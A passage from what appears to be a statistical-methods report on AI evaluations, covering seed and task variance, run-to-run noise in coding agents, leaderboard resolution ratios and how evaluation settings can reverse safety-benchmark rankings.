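| Sign-flip test on task averages | 48 tasks | 0.23 | −3.6 to 20.2 |
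| t test on seed differences | 3 seeds | 0.020 | 3.2 to 13.5 |
| Sign-flip test on seed differences | 3 seeds | 0.25 | unlimited |

The McNemar test on 19 gains and 7 regressions would be appropriate for 144 unrelated tasks with one run each. This experiment has three runs of each of 48 tasks, so the developer can't use the test to answer either question. Its p-value is below 0.05 only because it counts the same few tasks repeatedly.

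The sign-flip test on task averages starts with the mean of the three differences for each task. Six tasks have an average of +1, two have −1, one has +1/3, one has −1/3 and the other 38 have zero. Flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, so only the other ten tasks affect the result, and they have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns. The observed averages add up to 4, and 240 of the patterns give a total of at least 4 or at most −4, so p is 240/1,024, or 0.23. The interval beside it in the table comes from a t calculation on the 48 averages.

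This is the right analysis for a claim about the task population, because it treats the tasks as the sample. A new experiment would use 48 new tasks, and the variation among the current tasks is the best available guide to how much its result might differ. Each task's average already includes the random variation in individual answers. Cao and colleagues similarly paired conditions by seed in their psychological tasks but computed confidence intervals by resampling tasks. If the seeds controlled training, the same analysis would apply only to these three trained models, and its interval would be too narrow for a claim about the training recipe.

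Both analyses of the seed differences test whether the improvement would recur on these 48 tasks under new seeds, which in the example means new answers from the same two models. The t test gives fairly strong evidence that it would, but the sign-flip test can't determine whether it would. They differ because the t test assumes normality. Neither provides evidence about other tasks. A developer who reported "p = 0.020 across three seeds" as evidence that the change improves coding ability would be using a fixed-task result to support a claim about the population of tasks.

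### Crossed mixed models

A claim about both new tasks and new training seeds has to allow for variation from both. The usual tool is a mixed model with crossed random effects. The effects are crossed because every task appears under every seed. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that a factor is random when the researcher regards its levels as a sample from a larger population and wants to generalise to that population. The levels here are seeds and tasks, whereas in psychology they are often people and test items.

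The model for the differences is the sum of parts set out above, and it estimates all three variances together. Modeling the raw passes and fails requires more terms. A random intercept for each task lets some tasks be harder than others, and a random slope lets the change help on some tasks and hurt on others. Without the slopes, the model assumes the change has the same effect on every task (on the model's own scale), and it will usually understate the uncertainty about new tasks.

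Researchers in other fields have often treated their materials as fixed even when they wanted to generalise beyond them. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* observes that few scientists would trust a brain-imaging study that compared five people with five others, yet many draw general conclusions from equally few pictures or words. An alignment experiment with 48 tasks and three training seeds has the opposite imbalance, since it has a moderate number of materials (the tasks) but very few "subjects" (the seeds).

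Three seeds give a very poor estimate of seed variance. If seed differences are normal, a 95% interval for their true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the observed value. In the example, where the observed value is 1 task, the interval runs from about half a task to six tasks. With ten seeds, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value. Adding tasks doesn't fix the estimate. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) notes that the variance between groups (here, seeds) can't be estimated consistently while the number of groups stays fixed.

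The software often reports a seed variance of zero. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* warns of this when a factor has fewer than five levels. If the true seed variance equaled the residual variance of one seed's average over 48 tasks, the standard estimate from three seeds would still be zero about 39% of the time. An analyst might then wrongly conclude that the choice of seed doesn't matter.

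Clustering by both task and seed also fails with so few seeds. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), the usual two-way formula adds the variance calculated by task to the variance calculated by seed, then subtracts the variance calculated by individual run to avoid double counting. In the example, the three sums of squares are 71, 2 and 25, so the standard error is √(71 + 2 − 25)/144, or 4.8 points. This is smaller than the 5.9 points from clustering by task alone, although accounting for another source of uncertainty shouldn't make the estimate more precise. Omitting the subtraction, which the guide describes as valid under some assumptions, gives 5.9 points.

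Convention determines how many seeds count as enough. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, report rules of thumb of five to eight levels in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology, and say that these thresholds seem arbitrary. In their simulations, the number of levels strongly affected both power and false positives. They recommend starting with a mixed model regardless of the number of levels, and treating the factor as fixed only if a variance estimate is zero. With three training seeds, treating the seed as fixed limits the conclusion to those three models, but the data can support that conclusion.

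### When all three seeds agree

A developer might object to these calculations, arguing that the improvement looks real because the changed version did better under all three seeds.

How surprising this agreement is depends on the ICC of the differences. If the ICC is close to zero, the three seeds are nearly independent, and a change with no effect would still give three differences in the same direction about one time in four. If the ICC is high, agreement is more likely, because every seed uses the same 48 tasks, including any excess of tasks that happen to favour the changed version. If the change had no average effect on the wider kind of task, and the variances were those of the constructed example, all three seeds would agree about 77% of the time under a normal approximation.

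Wang gives an extreme case in which two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test will give the same two-question lead every time. But with a 50% chance of a correct answer on each question, the number correct on a new set of 100 questions has a standard deviation of five, so the lead could easily disappear.

The developer is right to give agreement between seeds some weight, because it is evidence that the improvement on these tasks didn't depend on one lucky set of answers or, with training seeds, on one lucky model. When answers vary much more than tasks do, as Wang found for two training runs that started from the same saved model, averaging over more seeds also improves a claim about the wider population of tasks. In the constructed example, however, the eight tasks with the same gain or regression under every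 seed contribute a net +4 to each seed's total, and the two unstable tasks account for all the variation between +3 and +5.

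## How much scores change when the same evaluation is repeated

In the constructed example, each version has the same outcome under all three seeds on 46 of the 48 tasks. Real systems are often less consistent. Researchers can measure a system's consistency by rerunning it unchanged on the same tasks, so that any difference between the scores comes from chance.

### Ten runs of the same coding agents

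*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports repeated evaluations of coding agents. Each agent was a language model combined with a scaffold, the program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in software projects, where unit tests check each attempted fix. The researchers ran all 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

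The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation of the ten scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

If 48 tasks behaved like the 500 and their outcomes varied independently, the standard deviation would be √(500/48), or 3.2, times as large. The median would rise from 1.5 points to 4.8 points, or 2.3 tasks. Averaging three runs would reduce it to 2.8 points, and the difference between two versions with three runs each would have a standard deviation of 4.0 points. An unchanged agent compared with itself in this way would show a difference of more than 7.7 points about one time in 20. The 8.3-point improvement in the constructed example is only slightly larger than that.

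Results on individual tasks changed more than the total scores did. For one combination, the researchers estimated that five attempts would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. About 37% of tasks would therefore be solved on some attempts but not all, equivalent to about 18 tasks out of 48. The most accurate combination for which they give these estimates still had mixed results on 27% of tasks.

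Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, on the full benchmark, detecting a two-point difference with 80% power takes nine runs per agent at the median standard deviation, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. With 48 tasks and three runs per version, the same formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 11 points. Detecting a five-point difference would take 15 runs per version. These numbers apply to claims about a fixed set of tasks, because the formula accounts only for variation between runs of the same tasks.

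### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

Six of the 12 combinations ran at temperature zero, with standard deviations from 1.0 to 1.8 points. Four of these were higher than the same agent's standard deviation at its usual temperature, and none was lower. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the individual increases could be chance, but there is no sign that temperature zero made the scores steadier.

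The variation starts with rounding in the software that runs the model. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds up thousands of products to score each possible token, and the software divides this work among many processors in a way that can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests are in the same batch. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores when it is run again.

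A tiny change usually makes no difference, because one token is well ahead of the others. When two tokens are almost tied, it can switch their order. The two runs then continue from different texts, and an agent's next command may also differ.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of an agent at temperature zero on a problem from Django, a framework for building websites. The first 93 tokens were the same in both runs, but the agent then proposed to "search" for a piece of code in one and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked inside a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed. For another agent, temperature zero moved the typical first difference between runs from token 5 to token 56, which was still very early in a long attempt.

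Temperature zero can also change what the evaluation measures. The agent built from DeepSWE-preview and the simpler scaffold solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. A developer who used temperature zero to reduce noise would have tested a much weaker agent and still had some noise. The columns for seeds 1, 2 and 3 would then be three repeats of the same evaluation.

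### A nearly constant total on 48 tasks

A smaller set of experiments, reported in Nguyen's *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), comes close to the 48-by-3 design. Nguyen tested an agent built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, on problems from public Python projects. The unchanged baseline attempted the same 48 tasks twice in each of three sessions, and succeeded in 19, 21 and 20 of the 96 runs in each session.

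These totals are stable because few of the tasks had mixed outcomes. In six runs of each task, the baseline never solved 34 of the 48 tasks and always solved five, so it solved only nine some of the time. The results were similar on a larger set of 128 tasks, with four runs of each task per session. The baseline succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 of 512 in the second. Over all eight runs of each task, it never solved 83 tasks and always solved ten, so all the variation came from the other 35.

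"Never" here means only that the agent didn't solve the task in these runs. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task would still fail it eight times in a row 43% of the time.

Nguyen estimates that the difference in score between two versions with 96 runs each would have a standard deviation of 2.9 points on the 48 tasks. With three runs per task instead of two, this would fall to about 2.4 points, well below the 4.0 points calculated from the SWE-bench agents. The small agent succeeded in only a fifth of its runs and had no realistic chance of solving most of the tasks, so luck affected its score less.

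AI agents wrote this report's analysis code and text, and other AI agents checked the work. But the outcome of every run is public, so anyone can recompute the totals.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is one measure of this consistency. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan et al., 2025) applied it to GAIA and FRAMES, two benchmarks for AI assistants. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, the paper found that stability varied with task complexity and model capability. A developer therefore can't safely assume that an ICC from someone else's evaluation applies to their own.

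### Why a stable total says little about new tasks

Repeating a session with the same 48 tasks keeps the same 34 unsolved tasks and five easy ones, while a new sample might have 30 or 38 unsolved tasks. In Nguyen's data, the baseline's total has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points when the same tasks are rerun. The variation between and within tasks implies a standard deviation of about 5.5 points if each session instead used 48 new, independent tasks from the same source.

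The true figure could be higher, because tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together. Among projects with at least ten tasks, the baseline's pass rate ranged from 7% to 34%. A set with more tasks from the easier projects would give the same agent a higher score.

Variation between repeated runs also affects comparisons between versions. One changed agent succeeded in 118 of 512 runs on 128 tasks, compared with 97 of 512 for the baseline on the same tasks. The 4.1-point improvement was 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from rerunning the two versions, so the two agents very probably differ on these tasks.

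There was much weaker evidence that the change would help on other projects. Nine projects showed a gain, six showed a loss, and most of the net improvement came from three projects. A test that treated the 19 projects as the sample gave a one-sided p-value of 0.0405, above the limit of 0.025 that Nguyen had set in advance. Both results are correct because the first supports a claim about a fixed set of tasks, while the second is about a wider population.

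### Choosing the best of several candidates

Three rounds of screening used the 48 tasks to choose which of several changed agents was most worth testing further. In each round, the changed agents and the baseline attempted every task twice, and the best changed agent was then compared with the baseline on other tasks.

| Screen | Changed agents | Baseline, of 96 runs | Best changed agent, of 96 runs | Lead in the screen | Difference on new tasks |
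|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 19 | 25 | +6.2 points | −0.35 points |
| 2 | 2 | 21 | 22 | +1.0 points | −0.39 points |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 25 | +5.2 points | +4.10 points |

None of the three agents met the conditions for a confirmed improvement. This doesn't rule out an effect of the change on the third agent, whose gain was unevenly spread across projects, because the test had only about a 50% chance of confirming a true gain of the required size.

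Leads like these can appear even when none of the changes has any effect, because the best of five equally good agents with a little random variation in their scores will usually have been lucky. Nguyen calculates that in a screen of this size, luck alone would put the best of five such agents an average of 2.4 points ahead of the baseline. With only two agents, the average lead would be 1.2 points. The chance of luck alone producing a lead at least as large as the observed one was 9% in the first screen, 59% in the second and 10% in the third.

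All five changed agents beat the baseline in the first screen, but they were all compared with the same baseline result. That result, 19 passes, was the lowest of the three sessions. A baseline score that is low by chance makes every changed agent look better, so the five wins are not independent evidence that the changes helped.

A third run per task would help only a little. With this agent's level of noise, the best of five equally good candidates would still lead by about 2.0 points on average in a screen of 48 tasks with three runs each. With the median noise of the SWE-bench agents, it would lead by about 3.3. Nguyen estimates that ranking candidates reliably would take about 830 runs per candidate, or 17 per task. A developer can use a smaller screen to find broken versions and choose a candidate, but needs new tasks to measure how good that candidate is.

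### When averaging more answers helps

Collecting repeated answers reduces only what Wang calls prediction noise, the variation between answers to the same question. It does not reduce data noise, the variation between questions. When two models are compared, both terms refer to variation in the difference between their scores.

Wang sampled about 1,000 answers per question from each model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The standard error from prediction noise was typically about twice that from data noise. At that ratio, averaging three answers per question instead of using one would reduce the total standard error by about a third, and averaging unlimited answers would reduce it by a little over half.

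Temperature affects how much of the noise comes from the model's answers (prediction noise) and how much comes from the choice of questions (data noise). On CRUXEval, a set of questions about short Python programs, prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2. The total was about the same at both settings.

For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives typical standard errors for a paired comparison of about 4 points with one answer per problem, and 1 to 2 points when averaging has removed the prediction noise. On 48 problems with the same noise, a difference would need to be about 14.5 points to be significant with one answer per problem. That threshold would fall to 9 or 10 points with three answers per problem, and to between 4 and 7 points with unlimited answers.

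Averaging helped more in a comparison of two training runs that began from the same saved model, where the standard error from prediction noise was about six times that from data noise. With a single set of answers on SWE-bench Verified, the two runs differed by 1.7 standard errors, too small to be significant. Averaging the results of five consecutive saved versions from each run raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. This shows that one run had produced better models than the other, but comparing training methods would require several runs of each.

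With only three runs per task, the two kinds of noise are hard to separate. The average of three runs still contains a third of the variance between runs, which a simple calculation wrongly counts as variance between tasks. In the earlier example, where score differences had a variance of 0.03 between tasks and 0.10 between runs, the averages would have a variance of 0.063, more than twice the true variance between tasks. Wang subtracts the leftover variance between runs. Without this correction, estimates for MATH500 with five answers per question were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

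The average score is also the wrong measure for some uses. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has a much better average, but if a program can check the answers and the system can keep trying, the first will eventually solve everything while the second stays at half. Wang warns that post-training, the later stage that includes most alignment training, can raise the average in this way by making a model's answers less varied.

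Wang's measurements come from tests that score whether answers are correct. Because they don't adjust for related questions, they may understate the uncertainty when tasks are grouped, as in the coding projects.

### Variation between training runs

The measurements so far come from already-trained models. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated variation in training from variation in evaluation. The experiment used two types of small neural network, one with memory between steps and one without, that learned to find and pick up a ball in a simulated grid world.

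Reveron-Fonseca trained networks with and without memory under the same 30 seeds and tested each network on 64 maps. Reveron-Fonseca then repeated each network's test three times with new random choices but no further training. The networks with memory succeeded 84.0% of the time and those without 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 points. The network with memory was ahead under 29 of the 30 seeds and tied under the other.

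The size of the gap varied from seed to seed. About a quarter of this variance came from chance during a single evaluation. The rest came from real differences between the trained networks, which repeating the evaluation can't reduce. The table shows how many training seeds each type of network would need for 80% power.

| True gap | Success rate, one evaluation per network | Success rate, three evaluations per network | Yes-or-no verdict, one evaluation per network |
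|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 seeds | 3 seeds | 24 seeds |
| 10 points | 11 seeds | 9 seeds | 93 seeds |
| 5 points | 43 seeds | 36 seeds | 369 seeds |

The estimate that three seeds are enough to detect a 20-point gap is optimistic because it relies on a normal approximation. A t test has to estimate the variation between seeds from just three values, and with the variation in this experiment, its power would be a little under 40%. A sign-flip test could never give a significant result with three seeds.

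The last column is for a rule that counted a task as learned if the network's success rate stayed above a threshold in two consecutive checks. This yes-or-no result was much noisier than the success rate. Repeating the same checks on the 30 saved networks with memory changed the result for eight of them. An alignment evaluation that reports only whether each trained model reached a target score would lose information in the same way.

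More seeds couldn't make up for too few maps. Some maps were harder than others for every network, so an estimate for new maps depends on which maps are in the test. Even with unlimited seeds, the margin of error for the networks without memory would be about ±7 points with 64 maps and about ±8.5 points with 48. Reducing it to ±5 points would take about 140 maps.

Comparing both types on the same maps removes much of this variation, but some maps favour one type over the other. Estimating the gap between the types to within ±5 points would take 21 seeds if the estimate only had to cover the 64 maps in the test, and 178 seeds if it had to apply to new maps. These figures imply that with only 48 maps in the test, the margin for new maps would be at least about ±5.4 points, however many seeds were used.

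Unlike the coding agents, these small networks were exactly repeatable. They ran on a laptop's main processor, and when Reveron-Fonseca repeated six training runs with their original seeds, the final networks were identical. Repeating a run with the same seed does not show what another seed would produce.

### How the measurements compare

The next table converts the published figures to a comparison on 48 tasks with three runs per version, except for the grid world, where it uses three training seeds and the original 64 maps. The conversions assume that the 48 tasks would resemble those in each study.

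| Study | Source of the variation | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues, coding agents | Repeated runs | 1.8 to 4.7 points |
| Nguyen, small coding agent | Repeated runs | 2.4 points |
| Wang, HumanEval | Repeated answers | 3.7 to 4.1 points |
| Reveron-Fonseca, grid world | Training seeds and repeated evaluation | About 6.7 points |

The first three rows measure the same kind of noise and give similar estimates, although the systems and tasks are quite different. The constructed example has a standard error of only 1.0 point for new answers to the same tasks. Rerunning an evaluation on 48 tasks could remove a difference of three or four points. Developers can measure the noise in their own setup by running the baseline three more times and comparing the new scores with the original ones, which takes 144 extra runs.

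The last row shows that a steady score from one trained model is no evidence that another training run would give the same result. It can't serve as an estimate of how much alignment training runs vary, because tiny networks learning from scratch may vary more or less than a large model does during further training.

The studies differ more on how much the choice of tasks matters. Wang found that when two models are similar, the choice of tasks usually adds less noise than variation in the models' answers. In Nguyen's and Reveron-Fonseca's experiments, it was the main obstacle to wider claims. The results differ partly because Wang treated questions as independent, while Nguyen grouped tasks by project. The grid-world comparison also involved two very different kinds of network. Two versions of one language model, tested on unrelated tasks, are closer to the case where extra answers per task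 help most.

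## Published rankings and safety comparisons checked again

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure includes papers with error bars but no formal test, so the share with a formal test may be lower. The papers came from six major conferences and appeared no later than 2024, so the review leaves out newer work and benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

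Some leaderboards publish the outcome of every question, which lets other researchers check whether the displayed differences are larger than chance would produce.

### The resolution ratio

Kotawala did this for two public leaderboards. Suppose two models answer the same N questions. The sample-size formula for paired results gives N*, the number of questions needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. The resolution ratio is

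q = N / N*,

and Kotawala calls a gap resolved if q is at least 1. For the six gains and three regressions under seed 1 of the constructed example, N* is about 370 tasks, so q is 48/370, or 0.13.

A gap can be statistically significant without being resolved. It is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, but q doesn't reach 1 until the gap is 2.80 standard errors. At 1.96 standard errors, q is (1.96/2.80)², or 0.49.

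A q below 1 doesn't mean two models are equal, either. On Winogrande, a set of 1,267 questions about ambiguous sentences, Mistral-7B-Instruct was right on 121 questions that Llama-3-8B got wrong, and Llama was right on 120 that Mistral got wrong. The net difference is one question, so q is practically zero. But the models disagreed on 19% of the questions, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2.3 to 2.5 points, so an equivalence test with a one-point margin would not show that they are equally accurate.

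The ratio is least reliable for small gaps, because N* depends on the observed gap, which is uncertain. Kotawala resampled the questions for the seven closest pairs on one leaderboard, all of them unresolved. For three of the seven, the plausible range of N* included the benchmark's actual size, so those pairs could have been classed as resolved.

### A p-value on either side of 0.05

In HellaSwag, models choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. In Kotawala's data, gemma-7b answered 82.47% of the 10,042 questions correctly and Llama-3-8B answered 82.02%. Gemma was right on 295 questions that Llama missed, and Llama on 249 that Gemma missed, a net difference of 46.

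If neither model were better, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √(295 + 249), or 23.3. The observed difference is 1.97 times as large, which gives a p-value of 0.049 under the normal approximation. The exact test gives 0.054 and the mid-p test gives 0.049. A bootstrap interval for the gap includes zero.

Only two of the four methods therefore find a significant difference. If one of Gemma's 295 questions had gone to Llama instead, all three p-values would be above 0.05. The resolution ratio doesn't depend on whether a p-value falls below that threshold. N* is 20,255 questions, so q is 0.50 and the benchmark has about half the questions it would need.

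### What the leaderboards could resolve

The HellaSwag pair is one of 40 comparisons that Kotawala took from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They cover every pairing of five open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. Eleven of the 40 were unresolved.

| Gap between the models | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 |
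| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 |
| More than 15 points | 6 | 0 |

These counts come from testing each comparison as if it were the only one. Using a stricter threshold to correct for testing all 40 roughly doubles the required sample sizes and raises the number of unresolved comparisons to 14.

Kotawala also examined the ten models from the leaderboard's second version that scored best on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions in 14 academic subjects. Four of the nine pairs with adjacent ranks were unresolved. The score gap was a poor guide to how many questions it would take to resolve a pair. The second and third models differed by 1.7 points and disagreed on only 3% of the questions, so 778 questions would be enough. The fifth and sixth differed by 1.9 points but disagreed on 26%, so it would take 5,787.

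A test with 48 questions would not resolve any of the nine gaps. The easiest to resolve is the 6.6-point gap between the fourth and fifth models, which requires 433 questions. With 48 questions from the same benchmark, that gap would be statistically significant only about 15% of the time.

The third and fourth models, CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b, come closest to a comparison before and after an alignment change. Judging by their names, the first was made by training the second further with ORPO, a method that trains a model to prefer some answers over others. Their outcomes differed on 52 of the 12,032 questions, with the ORPO model doing better on 32 and worse on 20. A random set of 48 questions would contain 0.2 such questions on average, and the exact test needs at least six.

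A comparison on 48 tasks can still detect some alignment changes. Models with adjacent ranks have similar scores by definition, whereas a developer may be testing a change meant to move one behaviour by 40 points. Preference training may hardly affect the knowledge and reasoning that MMLU-Pro measures, but it could reverse a model's response to most of a set of harmful requests. Kotawala's data also contain only one answer per question, so they can't show how much repeated runs would help.

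### Treating subjects as a sample

The number of unresolved MMLU-Pro pairs rises from four to six of nine if the analysis clusters questions by subject. Kotawala multiplies N* by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the average number of questions per subject, about 859, and ICC is the intraclass correlation of the paired differences. With three runs per task, the same factor was 1 + 2 × ICC. With 859 questions per subject, even a tiny ICC has a large effect. For the fourth and fifth models, an ICC of 0.036 raises N* from 433 to 13,621. For the fifth and sixth, N* rises from 5,787 to 39,009.

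Both pairs become unresolved after the correction, but the gap between the fourth and fifth models is still significant, at about 2.6 standard errors. The p-value for the gap between the fifth and sixth rises from about 0.00005 to about 0.12.

The correction matters only for claims about subjects outside these 14, which are too few to estimate the ICC precisely. Kotawala presents the result as a sensitivity analysis and shows that it depends on how the clusters are defined. Splitting each subject in half leaves five pairs unresolved, while grouping questions into four bands of difficulty leaves all nine unresolved. Random groups bring the number back to four, as expected.

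### Are Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks a sample?

The same question matters more for a benchmark with fewer tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks, with at least five attempts per task. An informal online reanalysis of its public results covered 26 agents and about 52,000 attempts. The analyst treated the tasks as a sample and resampled each task together with all its attempts. For 24 of the 25 pairs of agents with adjacent ranks, the analyst could not tell which agent was better.

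The agents were fairly consistent from one attempt to the next, with ICCs between 0.5 and 0.8, so treating every attempt as independent made the intervals about half as wide.

Suppose two agents each pass about 65% of their attempts, with an ICC of 0.65 and a correlation of 0.7 between their underlying pass rates across tasks. With five attempts per task, a gap between them must be about 7.2 points to be significant if the 89 tasks are treated as a sample, but only about 3.7 points if they are treated as fixed.

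The agents ranked fifth to thirteenth scored between 62% and 67%. By these thresholds, an analysis that treats the tasks as a sample could not separate any two of them, while one that treats the tasks as fixed could separate the best from the worst. Neighbouring agents in the group differ by an average of only 0.6 points, which is too little for either analysis to detect, so the choice of analysis matters most for agents several ranks apart.

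The analyst also described 23% of the 325 possible pairs of agents as statistically equivalent. The analyst found no significant difference within those pairs but did not run an equivalence test, so the agents in some pairs may differ by several points.

There is a good case for treating the benchmark as fixed, since its makers did not draw the tasks at random. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* reports that they chose tasks to keep the best models below 50%, and removed easier tasks and ones that nobody could reproduce reliably. An interval for "another 89 tasks like these" refers to a selection process that would be hard to repeat. Most benchmarks have this problem. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% used random sampling even in part. If the claim is only about these 89 tasks, only the variation between attempts matters.

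But people also use rankings to choose an agent for work that isn't in the benchmark, which requires a task-population claim. Even an interval that includes the variation between tasks covers only new tasks similar to those in the benchmark, and a company's own tasks may be quite different.

The tasks also change between versions. The first release of version 3.0 has 74 tasks, and Terminal-Bench lists the two best agents at 34.4% and 33.8%, a difference of less than half a task.

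Researchers sometimes split such benchmarks into even smaller sets. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes a split of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 into 36 for development and 53 for a final test, with a similar mix of difficulty in each. The starting agent passed 21 of the 36 development tasks. If 20% of tasks were discordant, the minimum detectable effect would be about 19 points on the development set and 16 on the test set, compared with 17 on 48 tasks. Balancing difficulty keeps either set from being unusually easy, but it doesn't make up for the small number of tasks.

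### When the evaluation settings reverse the result

The analyses so far take the evaluation settings as given. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, tested whether other reasonable settings would change which model looks safer. They compared versions of Qwen, Mistral and Yi with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to run on consumer hardware, on five benchmarks:

- TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.
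- BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias.
- ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises implicit hate speech.
- XSTest tests whether a model refuses harmless requests.

The researchers kept each benchmark's questions the same but varied the prompt wording, the sampling settings, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method. This gave 48 usable configurations for each benchmark except CrowS-Pairs, which had 12.

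For two models A and B, let N₊ be the number of configurations in which A scores higher and N₋ the number in which B does. The disagreement rate is

min(N₊, N₋) / number of configurations.

A rate of zero means that the lead never switches from one model to the other, although the two may tie in some configurations. The maximum is 50%, when each model leads in half of the configurations. The table gives the rate for the least stable pair of models on each benchmark. The last column leaves out two settings with weaker precedent in published evaluations: a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a higher sampling temperature.

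| Benchmark | Disagreement rate | Different rankings of the three models, out of 6 | Rate with the narrower settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% (23 of 48) | 5 | 40.7% |
| BBQ | 43.8% (21 of 48) | 4 | 40.7% |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 5 | 44.4% |
| XSTest | 29.2% (14 of 48) | 6 | 33.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% (3 of 12) | 3 | 0% |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any ranking of the three models by choosing the configuration.

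The measure counts a one-question lead the same as a 30-point lead. With about 295 questions per benchmark, a gap between two models has a standard error of roughly three points, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. But the settings also caused much larger changes, with Qwen's score on TruthfulQA ranging from 14.0% to 69.3%.

Part of that range comes from measuring different things. One scoring method uses the answer the model writes, and the other compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. When Li and colleagues used only written answers, the highest disagreement rates on the four benchmarks that allow them were between 25% and 36%. When they used only probabilities, the ranking on TruthfulQA never changed.

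Scores also depend on the evaluation software. With the same nominal settings, three common packages gave the same Qwen model scores of 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7% on TruthfulQA. The packages scored answers differently and may also have used different questions, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. An early version of the researchers' own program cut off the end of long prompts, sometimes including the question. Fixing this and seven other errors changed one score by 51 points.

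Agents' scores also vary with the computing environment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the environment's configuration can change coding scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models.

### Why the usual intervals miss this error

In a 48-by-3 comparison, a developer would normally use one configuration for all 288 runs. If that configuration favours the changed version by four points, it raises the average difference by four points. Standard errors and bootstrap intervals measure how much results vary between tasks and seeds, so they don't register a shift common to all of them. Adding the configuration to the earlier formula gives

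Var(mean difference) = V(configuration) + V(task)/48 + V(seed)/3 + V(residual)/144.

With a single configuration, the first term isn't divided by anything, and the data provide no way to estimate it.

Pairing removes only the part of the configuration's effect that both versions share. If a prompt lowers both scores by ten points, the difference between them stays the same, but if it lowers one by ten and the other by four, the difference changes by six.

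If this unshared effect had a standard deviation of five points, the standard error in the constructed example would rise from 6.0 to 7.8 points for a claim about new tasks, and from 1.0 to 5.1 points for a claim about new answers to the same tasks. The fixed-task claim, which seemed much more certain, would lose most of its precision if the developer wanted it to hold under other settings.

The results from Qwen, Mistral and Yi are not an estimate of this effect for two versions of one model, which probably respond to settings more similarly than different models do. But alignment training can change how a model phrases its answers, and a scoring program that requires a certain format may then give one version a lower score because of its style. The effect may also depend on model size. In a smaller test with models of 32 and 34 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found that scores varied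 much less between configurations on ToxiGen, XSTest and CrowS-Pairs, but not on TruthfulQA or BBQ.

A developer can check whether a gain depends on the configuration by running both versions under several configurations. In the constructed example, the second and third seeds add almost no precision for new tasks, so those runs would be more useful with two other prompt templates. Three templates are too few to estimate the variance well, but they could reveal a gain that depends on one wording. Li and colleagues recommend publishing the exact settings along with the range of scores across a stated set of configurations. They acknowledge that a developer can still choose a set that favours the result they want.

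## Alignment experiments with few tasks and few seeds

Four alignment experiments are close enough in scale to the 48-by-3 design to show how such comparisons work with real systems. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varies the standing instructions of AI agents. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) measures how much worse a small model did on other tasks after preference training. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compares stock models with less restricted derivatives. *Acceptance Cards* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) sets out four checks for claims that a fine-tuning method makes a model safer.

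| Study | What changed | Tasks | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | System prompt | 40 software and 24 research tasks | Three full runs for two models, one for the rest |
| Yuan | Preference training | 160 items for each of three tasks | Eight training seeds |
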